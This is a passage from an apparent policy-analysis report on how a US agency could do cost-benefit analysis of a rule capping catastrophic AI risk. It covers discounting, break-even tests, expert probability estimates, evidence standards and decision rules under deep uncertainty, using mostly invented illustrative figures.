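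The change matters a great deal if the harm is far in the future. For a harm a century away, raising the rate from 2 to 3 percent removes more than 60 percent of the present value, and raising it to 7 percent removes over 99 percent. The change also matters if the agency counts the future generations that an extinction would prevent. With every future life discounted, the loss of a thousand years of American births equals about 180 million present lives at 2 percent, 120 million at 3 percent and 51 million at 7 percent, in addition to the 340 million people now alive. Under the 2003 rates of 3 and 7 percent, future generations would therefore add at most about a third to the loss, even if the agency accepted the total view.

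OMB's yearly rates for federal programmes under Circular A-94 are more up to date, but they do not apply to rules. *2026 Discount Rates for OMB Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2026) set the real thirty-year rate at 2.0 percent, the same as the default OMB had revoked for rules, and limited the yearly rates to uses such as deciding whether to lease or buy a building. An agency could easily be confused, because the main text of Circular A-94, issued in 1992, includes regulatory impact analysis in its scope.

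The yearly rates would also be awkward to use in regulation because they vary so much. In a table from OMB (2023), the thirty-year rate is 3.2 percent for 2003, minus 0.3 percent for 2021 and 2.5 percent for 2024. At a negative rate, future harm would count for more than the same harm today.

### The Ramsey formula and the risk of extinction

Economists can also build a discount rate from its parts, using a formula from the mathematician Frank Ramsey's work of 1928:

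r = δ + η × g

Here δ is pure time preference (how much less people value wellbeing simply because it comes later), g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and η measures how fast an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If δ is 0.5 percent, g is 1.5 percent and η is 1.4 (the exponent OMB used for its income weights), the discount rate is 2.6 percent.

OMB did not trust the formula enough to base its default rate on it. With the same growth and η, matching a 2 percent market rate would require a δ of minus 0.1 percent, meaning that people care slightly more about the future than about the present. OMB considered a negative δ implausible and noted that real yields do not appear to follow economic growth as the formula implies. Agencies could still use the approach after conferring with OMB.

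AI could make the growth term large. If it raised growth to 5 percent a year, the same formula would give a discount rate of 7.5 percent, close to the old rate for capital. A disaster decades away would then count for much less, because it would strike people far richer than those paying to prevent it. But richer people would also pay more to avoid dying, which would offset much of this effect.

Some commenters asked OMB to remove pure time preference, arguing that one generation's impatience is no reason to discount the welfare of the next. OMB answered that this preference is probably at least partly rational, because a person may die before a benefit arrives and society may become extinct. If the chance of extinction is q a year, a benefit due in t years arrives with probability (1 − q)^t, and weighting the benefit by that probability is almost the same as adding q to the discount rate.

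This makes any rule meant to prevent extinction hard to evaluate, because the rule changes the discount rate that analysts use to judge it. Suppose that the event in the example would end society instead of killing a million people, and that the rest of the discount rate is 2 percent. The table shows the present value of a benefit of $1 a year that lasts as long as society does.

| Invented figures | Yearly chance of extinction | Discount rate | Value today of $1 a year |
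|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 1 in 1,000 | 2.1 percent | $47.62 |
| Option A | 1 in 10,000 | 2.01 percent | $49.75 |
| Option B | 1 in 100,000 | 2.001 percent | $49.98 |

Option A raises the present value of everything the country expects to enjoy in the future by about 4.5 percent. An analyst who used a discount rate of 2.1 percent throughout would miss that gain. The consistent method is to value the future twice, using the chance of survival with the rule and then without it, and count the difference as a benefit of the rule. If the yearly chance of catastrophe without a rule were 1 in 100, Option A would raise the value of the future by about half.

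An agency cannot estimate the extinction term in its discount rate from market yields. The 2 percent default is based on yields from 1993 to 2022, when few investors were thinking about AI extinction. If investors began to fear it, they would have less reason to save, and real yields should rise. An agency that took its rate from those yields would discount the future more heavily because of the danger it was trying to reduce.

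The method also risks double counting. If an agency valued the deaths of everyone now alive at the VSL, it would already have counted much of what the future is worth to them. It could then add only the part of the gain that goes to people born later, so it would first have to decide whether to count their lives.

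## Break-even analysis and the evidence on probability

The example so far assumes that the yearly chance of the event is 1 in 1,000 without a rule and falls to exactly 1 in 10,000 under Option A. An agency writing a real AI limit would need evidence for both numbers. The 2003 version of Circular A-4 has instructions for benefits this uncertain, including break-even analysis, which works out how large an unknown benefit would have to be for a rule to cover its costs.

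### What the circular asks when benefits are uncertain

An agency first recalculates its results with other plausible inputs and reports the range. For a rule with effects above $1 billion a year, the circular also requires a formal probability analysis, in which the agency assigns probabilities to the uncertain inputs and calculates how likely each level of net benefits is. Where data are missing, the agency may use expert judgement. It can gather this by the Delphi method, for example, in which experts give separate estimates, see the group's anonymous answers and then revise their own. Options A and B would both need this analysis because each costs well over $1 billion a year.

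Suppose that experts think the baseline is probably low but might be very high. The table gives each possibility an invented weight.

| Yearly chance without a rule | Weight | Benefit of Option A | Net benefit of Option A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 60 percent | $0 | −$5 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 35 percent | $9 billion | $4 billion |
| 1 in 100 | 5 percent | $99 billion | $94 billion |
| Weighted average | | $8.1 billion | $3.1 billion |

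In the most likely case, Option A costs $5 billion and produces no benefit. It still comes out $3.1 billion ahead on average because the bottom row has a 5 percent weight. If the experts cut that weight to 1 percent and moved the other 4 percentage points to the top row, the average would become a loss of about $0.9 billion. It would be hard to defend 5 percent over 1 percent with much confidence, so the formal analysis would expose the disagreement without settling it.

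If an agency cannot assign even rough probabilities, the circular lets it present separate scenarios without them, along with any information on which is most plausible. The agency should also consider doing more research before regulating. Each year of further study forgoes $4 billion in net benefits if the 1 in 1,000 baseline is right, but saves $5 billion if the true figure is already below the cap.

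In *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, the law professor Farber (2022) finds this advice thin because the circular does not explain how to build scenarios or what to do with them. He includes runaway AI among the unprecedented catastrophes whose likelihood analysts may be unable to quantify. He proposes borrowing a framework from the federal rules on environmental impact statements, which agencies and courts already knew. Those rules required an agency to state what information was missing, why it mattered and what credible evidence existed. The White House withdrew the rules in 2025, so an agency could now use the framework only as a model. Farber also surveys decision rules that do not need a single probability, such as giving extra weight to the worst case.

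### Option A's break-even point

Break-even analysis runs the usual calculation backwards. The analyst takes the cost as known and solves for the reduction in risk that would just cover it:

Reduction needed = C ÷ (N × V) = $5 billion ÷ (1 million × $10 million) = 5 in 10,000 a year

Option A breaks even if it cuts the yearly chance of the event by 5 in 10,000, which is equivalent to preventing one such event every 2,000 years on average. The example assumes a cut of 9 in 10,000, well above that threshold. If the yearly chance without a rule is below 5 in 10,000, Option A fails to break even, even if it makes the event impossible. If companies reduce the risk only as far as the cap requires, the chance without a rule must be at least 6 in 10,000 for Option A to break even.

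The answer changes enormously with the size of the event:

| Americans killed in one event | Value of preventing it | Reduction Option A needs |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | $500 million | Ten events a year |
| 10,000 | $100 billion | 1 in 20 a year |
| 1 million | $10 trillion | 5 in 10,000 a year |
| 10 million | $100 trillion | 5 in 100,000 a year |
| Everyone | $3.4 quadrillion | About 1 in 680,000 a year |

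The first row roughly matches the FRONTIER Act's threshold for a catastrophic risk. An agency that justified Option A only by incidents of that size would have to claim that the rule stopped ten of them a year, which is implausible. The case for spending $5 billion a year therefore depends on events much larger than the bill's threshold, and the evidence is weakest for those events.

Break-even analysis can sometimes show that an option fails without evidence on the baseline risk. Moving from Option A to Option B costs another $4 billion, so it must cut the probability of catastrophe by a further 4 in 10,000 to break even. Option A leaves only 1 in 10,000 to remove, so the move cannot break even.

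### Homeland Security's rules against terrorism

The Department of Homeland Security has faced a similar problem since its creation, because it regulates to prevent attacks that are rare, deliberate and hard to predict. Farrow and Shapiro (2009), in *The Benefit-Cost Analysis of Security Focused Regulations*, observed that such rules had largely not undergone the analysis that other major rules do, partly because the probabilities were poorly understood. The department used break-even analysis instead.

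Its best-known example concerns airport body scanners. In 2011, a federal appeals court ordered the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the department's passenger-screening agency, to seek public comment on scanners it was already using. TSA's 2013 proposal had no break-even analysis, and the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre, scored the supporting analysis 11 out of 30. In response to comments, TSA added a break-even calculation to the final rule, *Passenger Screening Using Advanced Imaging Technology* (2016).

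The scanners cost about $2.15 billion between 2008 and 2017, according to GAO's *Department of Homeland Security, Transportation Security Administration* (2016). TSA calculated that they would break even if they prevented one attack every 5.25 to 23.5 years, depending on the size of the aircraft. At an average of about $215 million a year, those frequencies imply direct losses of roughly $1.1 billion to $5 billion per attack. TSA left out indirect costs and damage to the wider economy. Including them would have made the test easier to pass.

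OMB reviewed the rule, and GAO found that TSA had followed the required procedures but did not judge whether the scanners were worth the money. The appeals court later denied the challenges in *Competitive Enterprise Institute v. United States Department of Homeland Security*. So a rule costing hundreds of millions of dollars a year took effect although TSA never estimated how many attacks the scanners would prevent.

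Past plots provide at least some evidence on whether the scanners prevent one attack every 5 or 20 years. TSA pointed to a man who tried to detonate a bomb hidden in his underwear on a flight over the United States in December 2009, and to a similar plot in 2012. Neither is a clear example of an attack the scanners would have stopped, because the 2009 bomber boarded in Amsterdam and the authorities foiled the 2012 plot. In a 2011 paper, John Mueller and Mark Stewart allowed for bombs the scanners would miss and plots other security measures would stop anyway. They concluded that the scanners would be worth their cost only if more than one attack every two years would otherwise originate from American airports. TSA's threshold looks far easier to meet largely because it is stated in terms of attacks the scanners actually prevent, and it is hard to know how many of those there are.

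Another weakness is that the agency chooses which disaster to analyze. In 2007, TSA proposed Secure Flight, which would have required airlines to submit passenger details 72 hours before departure. OIRA (2007) complained in a letter that the least costly attack in the proposal's break-even analysis cost more than the most costly one in the analysis of a sister rule, although both rules were meant to stop very similar attacks. Assuming a costlier attack lowers the number of attacks a rule has to prevent to break even. The letter, which Dudley signed while she ran OIRA, asked for at least one less costly scenario that overlapped with the sister rule's, but it did not object to the method. An AI agency should expect the same request, since assuming 10 million deaths instead of 1 million makes Option A's test ten times easier to pass.

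Critics of break-even analysis say it shows that Option A must cut the risk by 5 in 10,000, but not whether it would. The calculation also hides assumptions. For example, an agency may count an attack as prevented when the attackers have merely switched targets. Defenders can reply that a threshold is useful whenever the true value is clearly above or below it. If a rule had to stop one attack a month to pay for itself, no one would need a precise forecast to reject it. This reply is weaker for AI, because informed people disagree about whether the risk is well above or well below 5 in 10,000.

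In 2007, researchers at RAND proposed a partial remedy. They combined a break-even analysis of a rule on travel documents at land borders with a probabilistic model of terrorism risk. With a baseline from such a model, an agency can express the break-even threshold as a share of the existing risk. Option A would have to remove half of a 1 in 1,000 risk but only 5 percent of a 1 in 100 risk. People may find it easier to judge whether a rule could halve a risk than whether it could reduce it by 5 in 10,000.

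### Estimates of how likely an AI catastrophe is

No AI catastrophe has occurred, so the baseline has to come from opinion, models or analogy. The simplest approach is to ask researchers. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that, within a century, AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of control over humanity's future. Spread evenly, that is about 5 in 10,000 a year, which happens to match Option A's break-even point for an event that kills a million Americans. It is about 350 times the break-even point for an event that kills everyone.

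Such surveys have weaknesses. AI researchers know how the systems work, but they have no special training in forecasting or in how societies collapse, and they face no penalty for being wrong. Most of the people invited did not respond, and the median rose to 10 percent when the question specified that the cause was humans' inability to control AI.

Forecasting panels try to improve their estimates by choosing people with a record of accuracy and giving them time and arguments to consider. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament brought together 89 superforecasters (people who had done unusually well in earlier forecasting contests) and 80 subject experts. The median superforecaster put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100 at 2.1 percent, and the median AI expert put it at 12 percent. Months of structured debate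 hardly narrowed the gap. Later events have not shown which group was more accurate. Both expected AI systems to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad around 2030 or later, and systems did so in 2025, but forecasters who underestimated progress did not necessarily underestimate the danger.

A narrower question may produce more usable answers. In 2025, the same institute asked 46 biosecurity and biology experts and 22 superforecasters about the yearly chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, an epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI could match a team of leading virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. Most expected AI to reach that level only after 2030, but testing during the study suggested that an existing model had already done so.

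Quantitative risk models break a disaster into steps. In 2025, Luca Righetti of the Centre for the Governance of AI published one that uses the results of biological capability tests to estimate the risk of terrorism. It multiplies estimates of how many people might attempt an attack, how likely they are to succeed and how many would die. If AI helped a meaningful share of science graduates make a virus as complex as influenza, he estimated, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15 percent to 1 percent. That would add about 12,000 expected deaths a year, more than ten times the 1,000 in the example, though his figure isn't limited to Americans.

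SaferAI, a French non-profit, applied the same idea to hacking in December 2025, publishing nine models that divide cyberattacks into stages. Experts, and language models standing in for experts, judged how a given score on hacking tests would change the number of attackers, their success rate and the damage. Such models let critics dispute one step at a time, but the link between a test score and a real-world attack still comes from judgement. Models built on current tests also become outdated quickly. A 2024 RAND exercise, which Carpenter and colleagues discuss in the insurance proposal described below, had teams play terrorists planning a biological attack and found that a language model made little difference. The systems it tested are now several generations old, and a rule takes at least half a year to pass through comment and review.

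| Source | Event | Chance as stated | Approximate yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, AI researchers | Extinction or permanent loss of control | 5 percent in 100 years | 5 in 10,000 |
| 2022 tournament, superforecasters | A tenth of humanity killed by AI | 2.1 percent by 2100 | 3 in 10,000 |
| 2022 tournament, AI experts | Same | 12 percent by 2100 | 16 in 10,000 |
| 2025 panel, biology experts | Human-caused epidemic, over 100,000 deaths | Up from 0.3 to 1.5 percent a year | 120 in 10,000 added by AI |
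| Righetti | Epidemic caused by a lone attacker | Up from 0.15 to 1 percent a year | 85 in 10,000 added by AI |

The yearly figures for the first three rows assume that the risk is the same every year, which hardly anyone believes. None of the rows describes the event in the example. An agency could still learn from them that serious estimates of AI catastrophe differ by a factor of five within a single tournament, and by more when the definition of the event changes.

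### Developers' ratings and insurers' prices

The companies that build the most capable models know the most about them, but their published assessments are mostly in words rather than numbers. Under the framework OpenAI published in April 2025, a model rated "High" could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one rated "Critical" could open new ones. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In a 2025 report on whether its models might sabotage human efforts to control them, Anthropic judged the risk very low but not completely negligible.

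Neither kind of rating provides a probability for the break-even test. A company could reasonably call both 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 "very low", but Option A gains $4 billion a year at the first probability and loses $5 billion at the second. Each rating also covers only one company's models and usually describes what a model could do, which is only one factor in whether a catastrophe happens. Companies have sometimes, sensibly, applied stricter safeguards as a precaution without establishing that a model had crossed the threshold, so a rating does not always reflect a finding that it had. The companies are also assessing their own products.

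In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) recommended that developers borrow methods from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, including Delphi panels and matrices that combine the likelihood of a harm with its severity. They warned that these methods would not be sufficient for catastrophic risks and advised developers to test models for dangerous capabilities as well.

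Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) make a more ambitious proposal in *Dark Speculation*. They note that analysts cannot give a probability to an event no one has imagined, and that people tend to assume the future will be no worse than the past. They would have one team write detailed accounts of possible AI disasters, while insurance underwriters separately estimated the likelihood and damage of each. Officials would combine the results. The two groups would repeat the exercise regularly to identify more events that no one had yet imagined. In the simplest version of their model, events arrive at random at a steady rate and each causes a random loss, so the expected yearly loss is the average number of events per year times the average loss per event, as in the example. Adding up many scenarios could replace the single invented event with a list that critics could examine.

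Keeping the two groups apart is a sensible precaution, because writers may come to believe their own stories. Detail also helps, since an underwriter who has to trace every step of a plot will notice which steps are hard. Carpenter and colleagues expect this to restrain both excessive pessimism and complacency.

Their main precedent is weaker than it looks. In 2024, the federal terrorism insurance programme asked insurers how much they would lose if a car bomb scattered radioactive caesium over Atlanta. It specified the street corner, the wind speed and the weight of explosive, but did not ask how likely the attack was. Insurers have data on property values and medical costs, but they may know no more than anyone else about the chance that a terrorist obtains caesium or that an AI system escapes control. Insurers normally risk their own money when they set a price, and underwriters who estimated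 probabilities for the government without selling a policy would lack that discipline. Carpenter and colleagues accept that their approach cannot remove the deepest uncertainty.

### What the rule would remove

Even a reliable baseline would not justify Option A. The agency also has to show how much of the risk the rule would remove, and evidence for that is scarcer. The reduction depends on three quantities:

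Reduction = p0 × s × e

p0 is the yearly chance of a catastrophe without a rule, s is the share of that risk that comes from companies the rule covers, and e is the fraction of that share the rule eliminates. The example sets s at 100 percent and e at 90 percent. A federal rule would not bind foreign developers without American business, and it could not recall models whose weights are already public. The table shows the p0 that Option A would need to break even under less generous invented assumptions.

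| Share of the risk covered | Fraction of that share removed | Baseline needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 90 percent | 5.6 in 10,000 |
| 60 percent | 70 percent | 12 in 10,000 |
| 50 percent | 30 percent | 33 in 10,000 |

At the original 1 in 1,000 baseline, the second and third rows would both fail. Someone who wanted help with a weapon might also switch from a regulated model to an unregulated one, as a terrorist might switch from an airport to a railway station. This would further shrink the reduction in risk, even if every American company fully complied.

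The 2025 panel on epidemics, unusually, asked about the reduction directly. The median expert thought that strong safeguards on AI models that stay under their developers' control, combined with compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA, would bring the yearly chance back down from 1.5 to 0.4 percent, a cut of 110 in 10,000. If Option A achieved that cut, the rule would cover its $5 billion cost as long as the average epidemic killed at least about 45,000 Americans. An epidemic at the panel's threshold of 100,000 deaths, spread evenly over the world, would kill only about 4,000 Americans, but Covid-19 killed more than a million. An opponent would reply that DNA screening is a separate and probably cheaper rule, and that the experts were judging safeguards that nobody had yet applied across the industry.

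Experience after the rule took effect would not settle the matter either. If the yearly chance of the event is 1 in 1,000, the country has about a 90 percent chance of getting through a century without it, and if the yearly chance is 1 in 10,000, about a 99 percent chance. A hundred quiet years would therefore be almost no evidence of whether the cap had worked. An agency would have to rely on indirect evidence, such as how often testers defeat a company's safeguards before and after the rule, or how many serious near misses companies report. Nobody yet knows how to convert that evidence into a yearly probability of a million deaths. Detailed scenarios could help, because an underwriter could price the same disaster with and without a particular safeguard, much as a home insurer prices a house with and without sprinklers.

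### The evidence standards an agency must meet

An agency cannot pick whichever estimate supports its rule. The Information Quality Act, enacted in December 2000 as part of a spending law, told OMB to set quality standards for information that agencies publish. OMB's 2002 guidelines require influential analyses to be transparent enough that others can repeat them and get much the same result. For risks to health and safety, agencies should use the best available peer-reviewed science and give a central estimate with upper and lower bounds. People affected by the information can ask the agency to correct it. Under a bulletin that OMB issued in 2004, a scientific assessment with a potential effect above $500 million in any year needs especially rigorous peer review, so the risk assessment behind Option A would qualify.

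These standards apply to the analysis and do not require certainty about the event. An expert panel's estimate could meet them if the agency published the questions, the individual answers and the method of combining them, so that anyone could redo the calculation. A developer's private test results or an insurer's proprietary model would be harder to use because outsiders could not repeat the work. The guidelines allow some confidentiality but call for extra checks on the results.

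President Trump added stricter language on 23 May 2025 with Executive Order 14303, *Restoring Gold Standard Science* (2025). Under the order, science that informs agency decisions should be reproducible, open about error and uncertainty, and "structured for falsifiability of hypotheses", among other qualities. Its definition of scientific information includes probability, statistics and the social sciences, so it covers expert surveys and risk models. Agencies must document how uncertainty carries through their models, and publish influential data and models where law and security allow.

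The order's passage on unlikely events matters most for an AI limit. Staff must be open about how likely their assumptions and scenarios are, and should rely on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary assumptions and scenarios" only "where required by law or otherwise pertinent to the agency's action". The preamble gives two examples of practices the order is meant to stop. The National Marine Fisheries Service adopted a worst-case projection of the right whale population that it thought was "very likely" wrong, and an appeals court overturned its decision. Agencies also used a climate scenario in which the world burns more coal by 2100 than estimates suggest it can recover.

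The order is better read as distinguishing unlikely events from unlikely assumptions, although it could also be read to rule out Option A, because a 1 in 1,000 event is highly unlikely by any ordinary standard. The fisheries service based its decision on its worst case, whereas an agency that multiplies a million deaths by 1 in 1,000 weights the event by its probability and states that probability openly, as the order demands. The event is also plainly "pertinent" to a rule meant to prevent it. A statute requiring a limit on catastrophe risk would strengthen the argument.

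The baseline is easier to challenge. An opponent could accept the multiplication and still call 1 in 1,000 overly precautionary, citing the superforecasters. The agency would do better to present the whole range of estimates and show that the rule's benefits exceed its costs even at the low end, if they do. For a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity, including 34 million Americans, the superforecasters' figure of about 3 in 10,000 a year would be more than high enough, since Option A would need a reduction of only about 1 in 70,000 to break even. For an event that killed one million Americans, the same figure would be too low for the option to break even.

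The falsifiability requirement is hard for any of these estimates to meet, because no observation within a reasonable time could show that a yearly probability is 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 10,000. An agency could test parts of a risk model, such as whether novices complete laboratory tasks more often with AI help than without it, but not the overall probability obtained by multiplying the parts together.

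An agency could also avoid the order altogether, because the order applies to actions that pertain to a national security or homeland security function only as far as the agency head decides, "in his or her sole and exclusive discretion". This exemption is far easier to use than the security exemption from the ten-for-one requirement, which needs OIRA's agreement. The agency would still have to follow the Information Quality Act guidelines and meet the circular's requirement for a formal probability analysis.

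A senior appointee in the agency handles complaints under the order. This process is normally the only way to pursue a violation, and the order gives nobody a right to sue. A developer who thought the baseline was exaggerated could complain there or challenge it in court under the Administrative Procedure Act.

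## Giving extra weight to the worst case

Option A's $9 billion benefit is an average. Risk-averse people would pay more than the average to avoid a small chance of disaster, just as homeowners pay more for fire insurance than they expect to get back in claims. An agency that allows for this may end up with a stricter cap.

### What a risk-averse public would pay

Under the 2003 version of Circular A-4, agencies generally assume risk neutrality, valuing an uncertain loss at its average. OMB dropped that presumption in 2023 and explained how to calculate certainty equivalents, which it had already recommended in 1996 guidance. The 2023 version still let agencies use averages if a rule had only modest effects on each person, if people could insure themselves fully, or if evidence showed that the people affected did not mind the risk.

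The method does not raise the value of the deaths in the example, because the VSL already reflects people's attitude to their own risk of dying. Certainty equivalents matter for losses that the VSL leaves out, such as survivors' income. Suppose that each survivor normally spends $60,000 a year and that the event would cut this to $15,000 for one year. Let wellbeing depend on spending c as follows:

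u(c) = −c^(−0.4)

With this function, an extra dollar loses value as people get richer at the same rate as in OMB's income weights. If the yearly chance of the event is p, the certainty equivalent K is the sure payment that is just as bad for the person as the risk:

u(60,000 − K) = (1 − p) × u(60,000) + p × u(15,000)

K is about $11.10 a year under Option A and $1.10 under Option B, so B's extra safety is worth about $10 to each person. The average loss it avoids is $4.05. The table shows the total of these amounts over 340 million people, plus the $0.9 billion for the extra lives B saves. Moving from A to B is worthwhile if the total exceeds the extra cost of $4 billion.

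| Fall in survivors' spending for one year (invented) | Benefit of moving from A to B, using averages | Benefit with risk aversion |
|---|---|---|
| 25 percent | $1.4 billion | $1.5 billion |
| 50 percent | $1.8 billion | $2.4 billion |
| 75 percent | $2.3 billion | $4.3 billion |

Risk aversion changes the recommendation only in the last row. The two methods give nearly the same answer for a fall in consumption of roughly a fifth, which is what the United States experienced in the Great Depression. Duration can matter more, since B would be worth its cost even at the average if a 25 percent fall lasted ten years.

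OMB quotes Dudley's objection that people may dislike gambles when they face only a few, but regulation covers large populations, for which the average payoff over many trials is more relevant. She considered risk aversion an ingrained habit that "leads to irrational choices in the modern context". Her point about averages works well for car crashes, because a large country has so many separate crashes that the yearly total hardly varies. It is much weaker for a single event that would hit everyone in the same year, because no luckier group would offset the loss.

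OMB agreed that risk aversion is unimportant when effects on individuals are small, but replied that some risks are large and concentrated enough for it to matter. It also suspected that Dudley had confused risk aversion with loss aversion, the bias of minding a loss more than an equal gain. Risk aversion follows from the ordinary assumption that a dollar matters more to a poorer person, and requires no bias.

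A group of 29 business organisations called the presumption of risk aversion arbitrary and cited critics of the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should act against serious threats before science has settled how likely they are. OMB answered that risk aversion differs from the precautionary principle, which recommends "a degree of caution in excess of the welfare-maximizing choice". In the example, the $10 is what each person would pay, so an agency that counted it would not be adding extra caution of its own.

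Another objection is practical. In *Proposed Revisions to Circular A-4, Regulatory Analysis*, Fraas, Graham and colleagues (2023) called certainty equivalents "highly impractical" and said that agencies rarely calculate them. John Graham ran OIRA when it issued the 2003 circular. OMB pointed to research on flood protection and a 2022 Agriculture Department rulemaking on poultry contracts, but two examples hardly show that the method is routine, and neither concerns a disaster on a national scale.

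Mondaq's *Why Is Risk Aversion Unaccounted for in Environmental Policy Evaluations* distinguishes two cases. Risk neutrality makes sense when the only uncertainty is about a rule's own costs and benefits, because a large population shares them. It makes less sense when people already face a danger, such as catastrophic climate change, and the rule would reduce it. An AI limit falls under the second case.

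### When the largest disasters dominate

So far, the event in the example kills exactly one million people. A real disaster could be of any size, and the average death toll depends on how quickly disasters become rarer as they get larger. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, uses share prices to illustrate this. The largest monthly fall in the S&P 500 between 1871 and 2021 was 26.4 percent. If monthly changes had followed a bell curve with the same average and spread, the worst fall would have been about 15 percent. A distribution has a fat tail when extreme outcomes are more common than under a bell curve, as they are for share prices, pandemics, wars and earthquakes.

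A common way to describe a fat tail is a power law. If p is the yearly chance of an event that kills at least a million people, the chance of one that kills at least x people is:

Chance = p × (1 million ÷ x)^a

The tail is fatter when a is smaller. The table assumes that each cap limits p and that no event can kill more than 340 million Americans.

| Value of a | How much rarer a disaster ten times larger is | Average deaths per event | Benefit of moving from A to B |
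|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 times | 2.0 million | $1.8 billion |
| 1 | 10 times | 6.8 million | $6.1 billion |
| 0.5 | About 3 times | 36 million | $32 billion |

B is the better choice in the second and third rows and the worse one in the first, even though the chance of a million-death event is the same in every row. No one can estimate *a* for AI disasters, because none has happened. In the second and third rows, the average is finite only because the size of the population limits the possible death toll. Without that limit, the average would be infinite.

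In a 2009 paper on climate change, Martin Weitzman reached a similar result for wellbeing, which he called the "dismal theorem". Even if harm follows a bell curve, people have to estimate its spread from limited evidence, and allowing for that uncertainty fattens the tail. He combined this fat tail with a function like the one above, in which wellbeing falls without limit as spending approaches zero. With that function, each further tenfold fall in spending makes the loss of wellbeing about 2.5 times larger. If each further fall is half as likely as the one before, each adds more to the expected loss than the last, and the total grows without limit. Taken literally, this means that society should give up nearly all its income to reduce a small chance of ruin.

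William Nordhaus, who pioneered the economic modelling of climate change, replied the same year that the theorem holds only under narrow conditions, namely that the tail is fat enough and that wellbeing can fall without limit. The second condition is hard to accept, because people take small risks of death for modest sums every day, and they would never do so if death were infinitely bad. Phillips-Robins adds that extinction limits how bad things can get.

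Nordhaus was right that no agency should act on an infinite expected loss, but a floor on spending makes the estimate finite without making it reliable. In the illustration above, moving the floor from a hundredth of normal spending to a ten-thousandth more than doubles the expected loss, and we cannot tell from market data which floor is correct. Nordhaus accepted that the choice of distribution matters a great deal. In a passage that Farber quotes, he compares rising emissions to spinning a "planetary roulette wheel" and recommends paying an insurance premium to avoid it, though he admits that the right premium is hard to determine.

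### Choosing without a probability

Accounting for risk aversion or fat tails requires the agency to attach some probability to each outcome. When it cannot, analysts call this deep uncertainty. In 1937 the economist John Maynard Keynes gave the example of the prospect of a European war, for which he thought there was no scientific basis to calculate any probability.

Most people prefer known odds to unknown ones, a preference economists call ambiguity aversion. Farber describes the classic experiment, in which one urn holds equal numbers of red and blue balls and another holds them in unknown proportions. Most people prefer to bet on the first urn, whether they are betting on red or blue. No single belief about the second urn can explain this, since anyone who thinks it has fewer red balls than blue should prefer it when betting on blue. Farber thinks the preference may be irrational in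 a laboratory but sensible in practice, because complete disagreement between two models suggests that nobody understands the process, and the truth may lie outside both.

Suppose the agency knows only that the yearly chance of the event without a rule is between 1 in a million and 1 in 100. The table shows the total yearly loss at each end of that range, counting expected deaths and the cost of the rule.

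| Invented figures, per year | Loss if the baseline is 1 in 100 | Loss if the baseline is 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | $100 billion | $0.01 billion |
| Option A | $6 billion | $5.01 billion |
| Option B | $9.1 billion | $9.01 billion |

Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Here that is Option A, with a worst loss of $6 billion. The strictest cap is not always the maximin choice, because beyond a certain point extra safety costs more than the harm it prevents.

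The result depends on treating an expected loss as the outcome. If the outcome were the event itself, the worst case would be a million deaths under every option, since none of them makes the event impossible. Option A's worst case would also include its $5 billion cost, so maximin would recommend having no rule. Phillips-Robins raises a similar objection about pandemics, where maximin gives no guidance because no policy eliminates the worst case.

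A less extreme method uses a weighted average of the best and worst cases. The weight on the worst case, usually written α, expresses how pessimistic the decision-maker wants to be. Option A is $94 billion better than no rule at the dangerous end of the range and $5 billion worse at the safe end, so the agency should adopt it if:

α × $94 billion > (1 − α) × $5 billion

This holds once α exceeds about 5 percent. Even a fairly optimistic official would therefore choose the cap.

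The result reverses if the cap also holds back valuable uses of AI. If the country forgoes a yearly benefit of G under Option A, the cost rises from $5 billion to $5 billion plus G at both ends of the range.

| Forgone benefit from AI, per year (invented) | Weight on the worst case needed to choose Option A |
|---|---|
| None | 5 percent |
| $20 billion | 25 percent |
| $50 billion | 56 percent |
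| More than $94 billion | No weight is enough |

A forgone benefit of $94 billion is about 0.3 percent of US national output, which is small compared with what many economists forecast AI will add. If the forgone benefit exceeds $94 billion, the cap is not justified even under pure maximin.

The third approach averages over rival models while penalising disagreement between them. The economists Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji developed the best-known version. Suppose the agency gives 4 percent credence to a model with a baseline of 1 in 100 and 96 percent to one with a baseline of 1 in a million. On a plain average, Option A is about $1 billion a year worse than no rule. But if the agency squares each model's loss before averaging and then takes the square root, large losses count for more. Having no rule then counts as a $20 billion loss and Option A as a loss of about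 $5.1 billion, so the agency adopts the cap. Farber notes that this method requires credible weights for each model, so it is poorly suited to cases where nobody knows what all the models are.

He prefers the α method because it needs only simple arithmetic and makes the value judgement explicit. Officials would have to say which best and worst cases are plausible enough to consider and how pessimistic to be in balancing them. Politicians and the public could understand and dispute those choices.

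Researchers at RAND developed another approach, robust decision making, which does not produce a single score. Analysts run a policy through hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions, find the conditions under which it fails, redesign it and run it again. Option A fails when the baseline is low, because it costs $5 billion a year for nothing. A redesigned rule might spend $0.5 billion a year on testing and impose the cap only if the tests revealed danger. That would cut the weight needed on the worst case from 5 percent to about half a percent. This advantage depends on the tests detecting the danger in time. If they did not, the country would have paid for testing and would still face the full risk.

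Farber also mentions a "reliability constraint", which keeps the odds of a specified bad outcome below a set level. A numerical risk limit is a constraint of this kind. It lets Congress or an agency avoid choosing α, but an agency that cannot tell whether the present risk is 1 in 100 or 1 in a million will find it just as hard to tell whether a developer has met a cap of 1 in 10,000.

### The case against precaution

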